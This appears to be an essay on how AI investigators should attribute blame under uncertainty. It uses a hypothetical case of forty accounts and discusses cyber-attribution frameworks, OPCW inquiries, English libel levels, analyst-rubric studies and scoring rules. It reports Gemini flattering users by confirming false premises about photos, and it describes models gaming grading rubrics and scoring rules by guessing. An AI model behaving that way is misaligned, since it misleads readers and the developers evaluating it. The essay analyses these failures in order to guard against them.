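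In another test, Gemini correctly recognised a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv when the question was neutral. When the staff said they had read that the photo came from the Los Angeles fires and asked for confirmation, Gemini agreed and supplied supporting details. An investigator who asks a model to confirm that a firm is guilty risks the same result. The staff also added an Arabic street sign and military uniforms to a picture of the 2024 floods in Spain, and Gemini placed it in Morocco after the 2023 earthquake.

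These few striking examples from 2025 don't establish an error rate, and newer models may well pass all of them. Some later runs of the same kind of test gave better answers. But such changes make results hard to reproduce, because a second investigator who repeats the question next month may get a different answer and have no way to find out why. Treating a model's answer as a lead solves this problem. If the answer places a church in a particular town, the investigator can compare the church with dated street photos and publish the comparison, which anyone can repeat without the model.

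### From the machine to the party responsible

Even flawless verification mostly establishes what happened rather than who did it. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Lin distinguishes between attributing an incident to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, and to the party ultimately responsible.

Lin's example is an attack on a US military computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84, but George has taken control of it from a keyboard in Greece. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The group's leader, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior officer in Russia's security service. Two weeks before the attack, Ivan and Sergey had dinner. They did not talk about hacking, but Ivan mentioned problems with something going on at a military facility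 in San Francisco.

Investigators would reach Karen's computer first. They could look up its IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection, and ask the internet provider for the subscriber's name. This can fail if the provider has deleted its records or if many customers share the address. If all goes well, the investigators find software on Karen's computer that contacts an IP address in Greece associated with the name George. Even then, as Lin points out, they do not know that George pressed the keys.

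The dinner is the most instructive part because Lin tells the reader every relevant fact and it is still unclear whether Russia is responsible. Ivan may have been giving a hint, or only complaining about work. More computer evidence would not help, and even a recording of the dinner might not, because the answer also depends on what counts as responsibility. Naming the party ultimately responsible is partly a legal and political judgment, so a report that does so should state the rule it applies.

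Who needs to be identified depends on what the reader wants to do. A social network that wants to stop the posts from the forty accounts needs to identify only the accounts and perhaps the devices behind them. A prosecutor needs to identify the person who posted, who might be an employee, a freelancer or someone with a stolen password. A journalist who names the firm is claiming it was responsible, and needs evidence that it ordered or approved the posts. An AI investigator can easily treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another, because "the posts came from the firm's office network" sounds so much like "the firm posted them".

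In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) divide attribution into three levels. The tactical level covers how an intrusion worked, the operational level covers the attack's overall design and the attacker's profile, and the strategic level covers who was responsible and why. They expect uncertainty to grow as the analysis moves from technical questions to political ones. An investigator can learn from a file how an intruder got in, but has to treat a motive as a hypothesis and test it against others.

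They also warn that a lot of technical detail does not necessarily make the strategic answer more certain. This applies to AI investigators, which can produce pages of server addresses and timestamps with almost no effort. Those pages may prove that forty accounts acted together without helping to determine whether the firm or its rival was responsible.

The framework puts who and why on the same level, which is a drawback for report writers because the two need separate verdicts. Uncertainty also doesn't always increase in the order Rid and Buchanan describe. They acknowledge that an inquiry sometimes starts at the top, with a tip from an intelligence source, and reaches the technical evidence later. An informant inside the firm could make the attribution nearly certain while nobody yet knows how the accounts evaded the platform's filters.

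### Separate teams for separate questions

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) uses separate staff to establish what happened and who did it. Its Fact-Finding Mission in Syria determines whether someone used toxic chemicals as a weapon, but its mandate excludes identifying who was responsible. By early 2024, the mission had reported on 74 alleged cases and concluded that chemical weapons were used or likely used in 20.

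The Investigation and Identification Team looks for the perpetrators. Under OPCW's *Work of the Investigation and Identification Team* (2019), it can take up only cases in which the mission has already found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and in which an earlier joint OPCW-UN body did not reach a conclusion on responsibility. This order prevents investigators from treating a doubtful event as real because there is a plausible culprit.

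The team's fifth report, published in January (OPCW, 2026), concerns an attack on the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The Fact-Finding Mission had reported on the attack in January 2022. The attribution team then spent almost two years on the case, reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine. It traced the helicopter to Hama Airbase and found that the helicopter was under the control of a unit called the Tiger Forces. The unit commander's name is redacted in the public version.

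The team started from the mission's findings and checked them by taking its own measurements of the cylinder's remains and bringing in outside experts who had not worked on the incident before. It also used chemical evidence, such as corrosion inside the cylinder and traces of chlorine exposure in its paint, to assess whether someone had staged the scene. The former Syrian government had disputed such accusations, and the team looked for concrete information to support the government's position but could not obtain any.

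A developer could split an AI investigator's work in the same way, with one agent to establish what happened and another to work on attribution. The second agent would need the original files as well as the first agent's summary, or it would repeat any mistake the first agent made.

The OPCW team makes factual findings about who did what, but leaves other bodies to decide whether the conduct was unlawful and what the consequences should be. It therefore names a helicopter, a base and a unit without declaring anyone guilty of a crime.

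For these findings, the team needs "reasonable grounds", which OPCW describes as the usual standard of international fact-finding bodies and commissions of inquiry. OPCW says this means a sufficient and reliable body of information, which leaves much room for judgment. The wording also varies. The 2019 document refers to reasonable grounds to *suspect* involvement, while the Kafr Zeita report refers to reasonable grounds to *believe* that the helicopter dropped the cylinder, which sounds stronger.

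Judges at the International Criminal Court need reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a crime before they issue an arrest warrant, "substantial grounds" to send the case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. An inquiry that uses the reasonable-grounds standard may therefore find someone responsible on about as much evidence as an arrest warrant requires. An AI investigator that changes "the inquiry found reasonable grounds to believe" to "the inquiry proved" treats that evidence as if it were enough to convict.

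### Inferring what someone intended

People rarely write down a criminal purpose, so courts often have to infer it from the person's conduct. The test is strictest for genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The International Court of Justice will infer that intent from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference is reasonable.

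In 2015 the court applied this test to Croatia's case against Serbia over the wars of the 1990s. It found that Serb forces had killed and seriously injured many Croats, which are acts that can amount to genocide. But the pattern of attacks also fitted an aim of driving Croats out of the territory, so the court did not find an intent to destroy them as a group and rejected the claim. Its findings about the killings and who committed them still stood.

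In 2023 six governments, including those of Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, intervened in The Gambia's case against Myanmar and urged the court not to apply the test so strictly that findings of genocide become nearly impossible. Some innocent or lesser explanation is almost always conceivable, so the outcome depends a lot on how readily judges call it reasonable.

An investigator can use the method without adopting the threshold. For the forty accounts, the main alternative to the election motive was advertising revenue. If the firm spent far more on promoting the posts than they could ever have earned, advertising revenue becomes hard to believe as the motive. If the firm also showed the posts only in close districts and stopped on election day, very few explanations remain besides the election motive. Without such evidence, the 60% estimate for the intent claim means the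 election motive is the best explanation, but several others are still reasonable.

Investigators can make some claims about intent without identifying a culprit. Lin observes that they can often tell from a system's behaviour that somebody meant harm, long before they know who. If all forty accounts posted the same caption within the same two seconds, it is fair to conclude that someone deliberately coordinated them. That conclusion accuses no identifiable person, and it leaves the purpose open, since both advertisers and propagandists automate their posts.

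### Three levels of accusation in English law

English libel law already has a scale for how strongly a statement accuses someone. Law Gazette's *The three degrees, suspicious minds and hearsay* traces it to a 1964 case about a newspaper article headlined "Fraud squad probe firm". Lawyers now speak of Chase levels, after a 2002 case. The levels classify what a statement means to an ordinary reader, and that meaning determines what a publisher has to prove to defend the statement as true.

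| Level | The forty-account accusation | What the publisher must prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Guilt | "The firm ran forty accounts that passed off an old fire video as new in order to sway the election." | The firm ran the accounts and had that aim |
| 2. Reasonable grounds to suspect | "There are reasonable grounds to suspect that the firm ran the forty accounts in order to sway the election." | Facts, usually about the firm's own conduct, that justify the suspicion |
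| 3. Grounds to investigate | "There are grounds to investigate whether the firm ran the forty accounts in order to sway the election." | Grounds for an inquiry; the existence of one may be enough |

Level 2 requires more than other people's suspicions. In a 2012 case against Associated Newspapers, reported by New Law Journal, the publisher had to prove the facts that made the suspicion reasonable and could not rely on somebody's belief that the claimant was guilty. For the forty accounts, proof that the firm set up the shared advertising account would help, but the suspicions of ten bloggers would not.

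A judge decides the level by asking how an ordinary reasonable reader would understand the whole publication, so cautious words in one sentence may not change the overall meaning. Johnson (2022), in *TJM v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police*, considered a police officer's email about a serviceman. The email used "alleged" and "appeared", and acknowledged that prosecutors might not bring a charge. The judge still held that in the main it meant the man had committed two offences, because its other sentences adopted the complainant's account without qualification. An AI-written report with a careful paragraph on uncertainty and a blunt headline could likewise be read as asserting guilt.

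In *Pearson v Chief Constable of Essex Police & another*, Chamberlain (2026) read a police statement more mildly. Essex Police had announced that officers invited a woman to an interview about an alleged offence of inciting racial hatred, linked to a social media post. Allison Pearson, a newspaper columnist, sued, arguing that the statement meant there were proper grounds to suspect her. The judge placed the statement at level 3 because ordinary readers know that the police look into complaints before deciding whether to act, and because the statement itself described "an investigative stage review – nothing more".

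The police had not named Pearson, and the judge left it to be decided at trial whether readers would take the statement to be about her. Omitting a name therefore does not settle whether a report accuses someone, because a description such as "a marketing firm with offices opposite the town hall" may identify the firm just as well.

Level 3 statements can also be defamatory. The police in Pearson's case conceded that saying there were grounds to investigate the woman was defamatory. Even a vague sentence like "Questions surround the firm's links to the accounts" could well imply that there are grounds to investigate the firm.

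The law ordinarily treats someone who repeats an accusation as making it, which lawyers call the repetition rule. "According to a local blog, the firm ran the accounts" generally counts as a level 1 accusation unless the context clearly shows otherwise, for example because the report then refutes the blog. The rule is a problem for AI investigators because they spend much of their time summarising what other people have written. Even if a report cites its source, its publisher may still have to prove that the accusation is true.

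The same reasoning applies to the words "we assess". In the Pearson case, the judge explained that to establish truth, the police would have to prove that their assessment was correct, not just that they had made it. By extension, the publisher of an AI report could not defend an accusation by showing that the model produced it.

The levels lie on a continuum and do not correspond to ranges on the intelligence scale, and neither judgment uses percentages. A statement can mean, for instance, that there are *strong* grounds to suspect someone. "The firm likely ran the accounts" might fall between levels 1 and 2. An investigator who wants to control the meaning can treat each part of the accusation separately. For example, "Payment records show that the firm ran the accounts, but not why" is a definite attribution with no claim about the election.

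To defend a statement as true, a publisher must show that it is more likely true than not. If a court accepted the example's figures, this defense would fail for the full accusation, at 41%, but succeed for "the firm ran the accounts", at 68%. Even with perfect calibration, a system that published 100 accusations at 68% would wrongly accuse about 32 firms. The legal standard for a single claim is much too low for a system that can make thousands. People have already begun suing over false accusations by chatbots.

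English law also protects some reporting that the publisher cannot prove. In 2012 the UK Supreme Court held that a public interest defence protected a newspaper article about a police officer. The officer, who had sued, said the article meant there were strong grounds to suspect him of abusing his position. The following year Parliament passed a new version of the defence, which requires the publisher to have reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest. A log of searches, saved pages and rejected explanations would be good evidence of that reasonable belief. But presumably a person has to hold the belief, which is a strong reason for a human editor to read the evidence before an AI investigator's report names anyone.

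When an accusation turns out to be wrong, it can matter where the investigator publishes the correction. Essex Police updated the original web page to say that prosecutors had advised against charges and that the investigation was closed. The judge called this a "complete antidote" to the earlier text and held that the page as a whole was no longer defamatory, although the two earlier versions had been. If payment records later clear the firm, the investigator should say so on the same page that named it.

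## Studies of human analysts and their readers

The American intelligence standards rest on the assumptions that different reviewers will grade the same report alike and that reports which follow the rules are more often right. Researchers have only begun to test either assumption. The evidence is better on how well analysts forecast and on how people misread what analysts and AI systems write.

### Whether raters agree

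ODNI's evaluators grade reports with a rubric that turns Directive 203's standards into criteria and describes poor, fair, good and excellent work on each. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, ran two experiments on the rubric. They dropped the criterion about consistency with earlier reports, which left eight criteria and a maximum of 24 points.

In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students in London rated 27 reports on invented intelligence problems. The students were familiar with marking rubrics from education but had no background in intelligence. They had about half an hour to study the rubric. Three students rated each report. In the second experiment, 36 other students first calibrated their marking by spending 45 minutes in groups of two or three agreeing on marks for a practice report. Each then rated one of 13 reports alone.

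The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which compares how much the reports differ from each other with how much raters differ about the same report. In simplified form:

agreement = V(reports) ÷ (V(reports) + V(raters) ÷ n)

Here V is variance, the standard measure of spread, and n is the number of raters whose scores are averaged. If the raters' variance is twice the reports', the agreement score is 1 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.33 for a single rater and 0.60 for the average of three. By convention, a score below 0.40 is poor and a score of 0.60 or above is good.

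| | Without calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, three raters (95% interval) | 0.29 (−0.33 to 0.65) | 0.61 (−0.10 to 0.89) |
| Correlation with expert ratings | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Average gap between two raters, out of 24 points | 5.4 | 4.1 |

The first two rows match only by coincidence. The intervals are wide because there were few reports, and only ten of them had three raters in the second experiment. Both intervals include zero, and they overlap almost completely. The results are consistent with calibration helping, but they can't establish that it does.

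The design may also have made the calibrated raters look better than they were, because students who had calibrated together then rated the same report. If one group settled on harsh marking, all its members would give their report a low score, and the formula would count that as a real difference between reports. The correlation with experts does not have this problem, but it also comes from a handful of reports, and the experts belonged to the research project that had produced them.

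Calibration made raters agree more about how well a report expressed uncertainty, considered alternatives, discussed implications and used visual material. They still disagreed substantially about its description of sources, its logic and the accuracy of its judgments. Agreement also did not improve on how well a report separated information from judgment, the criterion that matters most for an AI investigator.

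Neither experiment tested whether highly rated reports were correct. Raters used the rubric's criterion "Makes accurate judgments and assessments" to record whether a judgment was unclear, conditional or unconditional, with the most points going to unconditional ones. The judgment "The firm ran the accounts to sway the election" could therefore get full marks on this criterion even if it were false.

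In a larger study, *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues had 15 raters grade the same 64 reports over four days, after two hours of training. Agreement was 0.37 for a single rater, 0.61 for the average of three and 0.90 for all fifteen, close to what the formula predicts. The researchers advise using at least three raters. Dropping the criterion on visual material raised the three-rater figure to 0.76, about as much as doubling the number of raters would have.

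Several raters also felt that they were ticking boxes, and one complained that the rubric "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when the writer had done it badly. Another noticed that a report could lose marks for explaining a probability wrongly, while one that gave no explanation still rated "fair".

### Whether well-rated reports are right

Manger and van der Weide compared rubric scores with accuracy in the *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies* (2025), published by RIEAS, a research institute in Athens. They used 105 reports that trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces wrote between 2018 and 2023, each with a forecast specific enough to check. Two raters reached good agreement after three rounds of calibration on 25 reports, which suggests that patient training can work even with this rubric. The raters then divided the remaining reports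 between them.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The trainees averaged 0.185. Reports with higher rubric scores tended to have somewhat better Brier scores (correlation −0.36). Rubric scores were also clearly higher for reports whose forecasts fell on the right side of 50% than for those on the wrong side.

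This is the best evidence so far that meeting the standards is associated with accuracy, but it's modest. Able trainees may both write better reports and make better forecasts, in which case teaching the standards would not improve forecasts. Accuracy was not significantly related to how well a report separated information from judgment or how well it described its sources.

Separating records from inferences is still useful, because a reader who can tell them apart can check a report and notice when it goes wrong, whether or not the writer's forecast improves. But developers who train an AI investigator to separate them shouldn't expect its attributions to become more accurate as a result.

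Manger and van der Weide left out judgments about intentions because they had no way to verify them. The rubric therefore remains untested as an indicator of whether intent claims are accurate.

### Using the rubric on AI reports

A developer could still use the rubric to grade AI reports, with some changes. The most obvious is to average the scores of several graders, but averaging only reduces errors that differ between graders. Three copies of one language model may all give too high a score to the same confident paragraph, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the score is right. Using different models, or a mix of models and people, would be safer.

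The complaint about headings becomes more serious when a model is trained on the scores. A model that earns points for including sections called "Information" and "Judgments" will learn to produce both headings, but it may well put a judgment such as "The firm ran the accounts" under "Information". A grader has to open the cited records and check that every statement under "Information" appears in them.

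Adding up the points also lets good presentation make up for a serious fault. A report that gets zero for separating information from judgment and full marks for everything else still scores 21 out of 24, or 88%. A minimum mark on that criterion would prevent this. I would also be wary of any bonus for unconditional judgments, since it would reward a model for leaving out uncertainty.

 Truth needs a separate test, on cases where the answer is known.

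### Forecasts by working analysts

Trainees and students may be poor stand-ins for professionals, whose forecasts are much better. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined almost seven years of reports from the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. Fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa had attached numbers to their forecasts in internal versions of the reports. Outside experts then determined what had happened.

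Across 1,514 forecasts, the average Brier score was 0.074, and 94% of forecasts fell on the right side of 50%. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, as events they called probable happened more often than they had predicted. They were more underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. The Dutch trainees were overconfident when they gave an event a probability of 50% or more.

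The Canadian figures leave out forecasts too vague to score. About a fifth of the numbered forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, and when the researchers included them with partial credit, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. Managers had also reviewed each forecast, often after consulting other experts, so the results reflect the organisation's skill more than that of the fifteen individuals. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) translated 2,013 verbal forecasts into numbers and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence.

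Consistent underconfidence is easy to correct afterwards. The correction that worked best on the 2014 data raises the stated odds to a power:

corrected odds = (stated odds)^2.2

The correction changes a forecast of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, to odds of about 11 to 1, or 92%. It reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. The researchers warn other organisations against copying the correction without first studying their own forecasts. Applying it to the attribution of the forty accounts would raise the probability from 70% to 87% with no new evidence against the firm.

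Good calibration on forecasts is weak evidence of good calibration on attribution. About a quarter of the 3,881 judgments in the Canadian reports were explanations, such as the probable cause of a past event. These are the judgments most like attributions, but the study did not score them. A forecaster finds out within months whether an election was postponed, but an analyst who names the party behind a covert campaign may never learn the answer.

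### Testing the analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach analysts structured methods meant to counter bias. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence in a grid, marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. For the forty accounts, the grid would have columns for the firm, its rival and perhaps a foreign government.

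*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested the method on fifty British analysts. Some had recently trained in it and used it for the task, while others from the same cohort had no such training and worked as they liked. All estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four invented tribes, given the size of each tribe and a set of clues. The researchers had invented the numbers, so they could calculate the correct probabilities.

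The analysts who used the method were slightly less accurate than those who did not. Their probabilities were also less coherent, meaning they broke basic rules such as adding up to 100%. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reanalyzed the experiment and found that the trained analysts skipped some of the method's steps and made less use of the tribes' sizes.

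The grid could lead someone to neglect such background rates. Suppose the rival has been behind nine in ten similar campaigns, and the only clue is a posting schedule that is twice as likely if the firm is responsible. The grid shows one item that fits the firm better, so the firm looks guilty. But the odds against the firm start at 9 to 1, and the clue only halves them to 4.5 to 1, which leaves a probability of about 18% that the firm is responsible.

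The researchers did reduce the average error, by 61%, when they adjusted each analyst's probabilities to make them coherent and then averaged them across analysts. An investigator who gives the firm 60% and the rival 50%, with no other suspects, can make the same kind of adjustment and get about 55% and 45%. Software can make this adjustment automatically.

The method is mainly meant to reduce confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, but results on this are mixed. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* notes that the British analysts had already shown little of that bias. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), participants with and without the method favoured questions that might clear the suspect, and those who were supposed to use it failed to apply it properly.

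This evidence is a reason not to assume that a particular grid will improve the answer, but it doesn't count against considering rival explanations. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue more broadly in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that agencies adopted their methods on the word of respected insiders, without systematic tests. Developers who prompt an AI investigator to fill in a grid of hypotheses would repeat that mistake unless they compared its answers with and without the grid.

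### How people and models read "likely"

Even an accurate judgment can mislead readers if they interpret its words differently from the analyst. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, gave 924 people statements containing terms from Directive 203 and asked what probability each statement conveyed. Without guidance, the answers matched the official ranges only 32% of the time. This rose to 66% when the range appeared in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)".

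The researchers also tried putting the ranges in a table that readers could click to open, and in a box that appeared when they moved the mouse over the term, but neither helped much. An AI-written report should therefore print the numbers beside the words every time, not just in a key at the end. The British practice of leaving the numbers out of the text looks hard to defend on this evidence. Even when the numbers were in the text, a third of the answers fell outside the official range.

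Language models also have to interpret words like "likely", for instance when they summarise an intelligence report. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, asked models to put numbers on 17 such expressions and compared the results with a survey of 123 people. GPT-4's answers differed significantly from people's on 12 expressions, and the older GPT-3.5's answers differed from people's on 11. GPT-4's typical figure for "likely" was 15 percentage points away from the human figure, but GPT-4 and people agreed on "almost certain" and "about even".

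Those models are long out of date, and their results are weak evidence about current ones. The test is still useful because it takes little effort to run and shows where a summary could go wrong. The language of the prompt also mattered, with GPT-4's probability for "we doubt" differing by 40 points between English and Chinese. An investigator that works across languages should keep the original expression alongside the probability it assigns.

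### Reading intent into events

Readers may also add an intent claim that the writer never made. In *It's No Accident* (2008), Evelyn Rosset gave people sentences about acts that could be deliberate or accidental, such as "He set the house on fire". People who had to answer quickly judged more of the acts deliberate. When Rosset asked others to describe what had happened, they tended to add an intention even to acts that are usually accidental, such as breaking a vase.

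Rosset concluded that people assume intent by default and need extra thought to set the assumption aside. But Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), in *Intentional Inferences Are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*, report evidence against such a general bias. Isolated sentences also give readers much less information than an investigative report does.

*Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (Joshua Knobe, 2003) reports an experiment that bears more closely on accusations. People read about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme after hearing that it will harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit. Of those who read this story, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would help the environment and the chairman cared just as little, only 23% said he helped it intentionally.

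The chairman's aims are the same in both stories, so people's use of "intentionally" depended on whether the result was bad. Suppose the firm ran the forty accounts for advertising money and knew the posts might affect the election. Many readers would say it intentionally influenced the vote, although that was never its goal. A report can prevent some of this confusion by avoiding "intentionally" and stating what the evidence shows about the firm's knowledge and aims: "The firm knew the video was old. We found no evidence that it was trying to change the result."

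Graders of AI reports face the same ambiguity. If one grader counts a foreseen side effect as intended and another doesn't, they will disagree about whether an intent claim is supported even when they agree on every fact. The grading instructions need to specify which meaning of "intended" applies.

### Trust in citations and uncertainty labels

People trusted chatbot answers more when the answers included citations, even random ones, in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025). Participants saw answers with no citations, one or five, and the citations were either relevant or random. Trust was lower among participants who checked the citations.

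In a randomised experiment on a representative US sample, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, also found that links increased trust even when they were wrong or invented. Highlighting that showed how confident the system was in its statements made people less willing to trust and share the information, whether the stated confidence was high or low.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes confidence labels will help readers tell strong claims from weak ones, and it gives companies a commercial reason to leave the labels out. The truthful notes that Łajewska and Balog attached to answers worked better, perhaps because they described an answer's sourcing or gaps. Readers can learn what is wrong with an attribution from a note like "no payment records found" without having to guess, as they would with "medium confidence".

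Sources can sometimes help readers catch errors. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer questions with a model's help. Explanations made them rely more on its answers, right or wrong. They relied less on the wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. People in an experiment have more reason to look at sources than people reading the news. A report that accuses anyone should therefore quote the decisive record beside the accusation, so that readers can check it without clicking.

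## How scoring rewards guessing or restraint

Developers who test or train an AI investigator have to score its reports, and the scoring rule they choose affects what kind of investigator they get. Depending on the rule, the best strategy may be to name a culprit every time, to state honest probabilities, or to leave out claims that fall short of a set standard. All of these rules require someone to know whether the claims were true, which is often impossible for claims about attribution and intent.

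### Calibration and the Brier score

An investigator is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability p that it states,

P(claim is true | stated probability is p) = p

The statistician A. P. Dawid set this standard for weather forecasters in 1982.

To be useful, an investigator needs both calibration and discrimination, which means its confidence helps tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give the example of a model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are right.

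The Brier score, which the Dutch and Canadian studies used to grade forecasts, depends on both. For a single claim,

loss = (q − y)²

where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Some papers, including *Calibration in Context* (2026), add the squared errors for "true" and "false" together, which doubles every figure.

The average loss over many claims splits into two parts, as *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) sets out:

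average loss = average of (q − r)² + average of r(1 − r)

Here r is the share of claims stated at probability q that turned out true. The first part measures miscalibration, and the second shrinks as the investigator gets better at separating true claims from false ones.

Suppose two investigators rate the same 100 attributions, of which 60 are true. The first rates them all at 60% and has an average loss of 0.24. The second rates fifty at 90%, of which 45 are true, and fifty at 30%, of which 15 are true, for an average loss of (0.09 + 0.21) ÷ 2 = 0.15. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second investigator's ratings help an editor decide which attributions to pursue.

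When Glenn Brier proposed the score in 1950, he remarked that forecasters could not "game" it, according to *Classifier Calibration* (2021). Statisticians now call such a rule proper, meaning that people get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If the true probability is p and the investigator states q, then

expected loss = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

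The investigator can't avoid some expected loss on an uncertain claim, but it minimizes that loss by stating the claim's actual probability. For a claim that is 68% likely, the expected loss is 0.22 for stating 68%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.32 for stating 100%.

The loss needs to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Without the squaring, if a claim has a 68% chance of being true, stating 68% would give an average loss of 0.44, while stating 100% would give only 0.32. The investigator would then do best by turning "likely" into "certain".

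### Three reports on the forty accounts

Three reports on the invented case could have these expected losses:

| Claim | Asserts everything as certain | Says 50% throughout | Gives each claim its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding (97%) | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Finding and attribution (68%) | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Full accusation (41%) | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

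The confident report scores worse than the uninformative one, which gives every claim 50%. The honest report scores best, but nearly all of its advantage over the 50% report comes from the finding. On the full accusation, the most damaging of the three claims, their scores differ by less than 0.01. An AI investigator can therefore have a good average score but judge accusations poorly, so developers should score each kind of claim separately.

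Suppose a grader gives one point for each true claim a report asserts outright, and nothing for anything else. The confident report's expected score is 0.97 + 0.68 + 0.41 = 2.06 points out of 3. The other two score zero, because they assert nothing outright. A report that asserted the finding and abstained on the rest would have an expected score of only 0.97.

A model could raise its expected score further by asserting the first two claims and denying the third. The denial is 59% likely to be true, so the expected total would be 2.24, even though the evidence does not clear the firm either. Right-or-wrong grading rewards definite claims, whether they accuse someone or exonerate them.

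The Brier score also has a weakness, because it is proper only for a fixed list of claims. If the honest report added 97 trivial and practically certain findings, such as the date of each post, its average loss would fall from 0.16 to about 0.005 even though its attribution had not improved.

A model that can choose its own answer may score best by giving one it knows is wrong and stating almost no confidence in it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* and show that an extra point for a correct answer removes the incentive. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models with a reward of this kind. For written reports, the grader can also fix the questions in advance, for example "Who ran the accounts?" and "Why?"

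### Why models learn to guess

In AI research, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations to two stages of development. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. It can learn spelling from patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The ownership of a small marketing firm may well be a fact of this kind.

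Later training is supposed to correct such errors, but developers choose models and methods largely by their scores on standard tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is the better strategy unless the guess is certain to be wrong.

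*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. But it answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

Giving the model a search engine helps it find answers but does not change the incentive to guess. If an AI investigator searches for payment records and finds none, right-or-wrong grading still rewards it for naming a firm.

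### A stated penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and to set the penalties to match. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake.) For the claim that the firm ran the accounts, which is 68% likely, the expected score is

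0.68 − 0.32 × 3 = −0.28

so the investigator should abstain. The best choice for each claim depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Penalty if wrong | Finding (97%) | Finding and attribution (68%) | Full accusation (41%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.36 | −0.18 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.88 | −0.28 | −1.36 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.70 | −2.20 | −4.90 |

A threshold of 0 is ordinary right-or-wrong grading, so the investigator should assert everything. At 0.5 it should leave out the motive, and at 0.75 it should also leave out the firm's name.

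Graders have long penalized wrong answers, for instance in some school exams. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, so the model doesn't have to guess how cautious to be. An editor could then use one model for two jobs, with a confidence threshold of 0.5 for a private list of leads and 0.95 for names in a published report. At 0.95, a false accusation loses 19 times as many points as a true one gains, which seems closer to the harm it does.

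Tan and colleagues prove that averaging threshold scores over a range of thresholds gives a proper scoring rule. If each threshold t has a weight of 2(1 − t), a claim stated with confidence q earns 1 − (1 − q)² points if true and −q² if false. This is the negative of the Brier score, plus one point if the claim is true. Stating 68% has the same effect as answering at every threshold below 0.68 and abstaining at every threshold above it.

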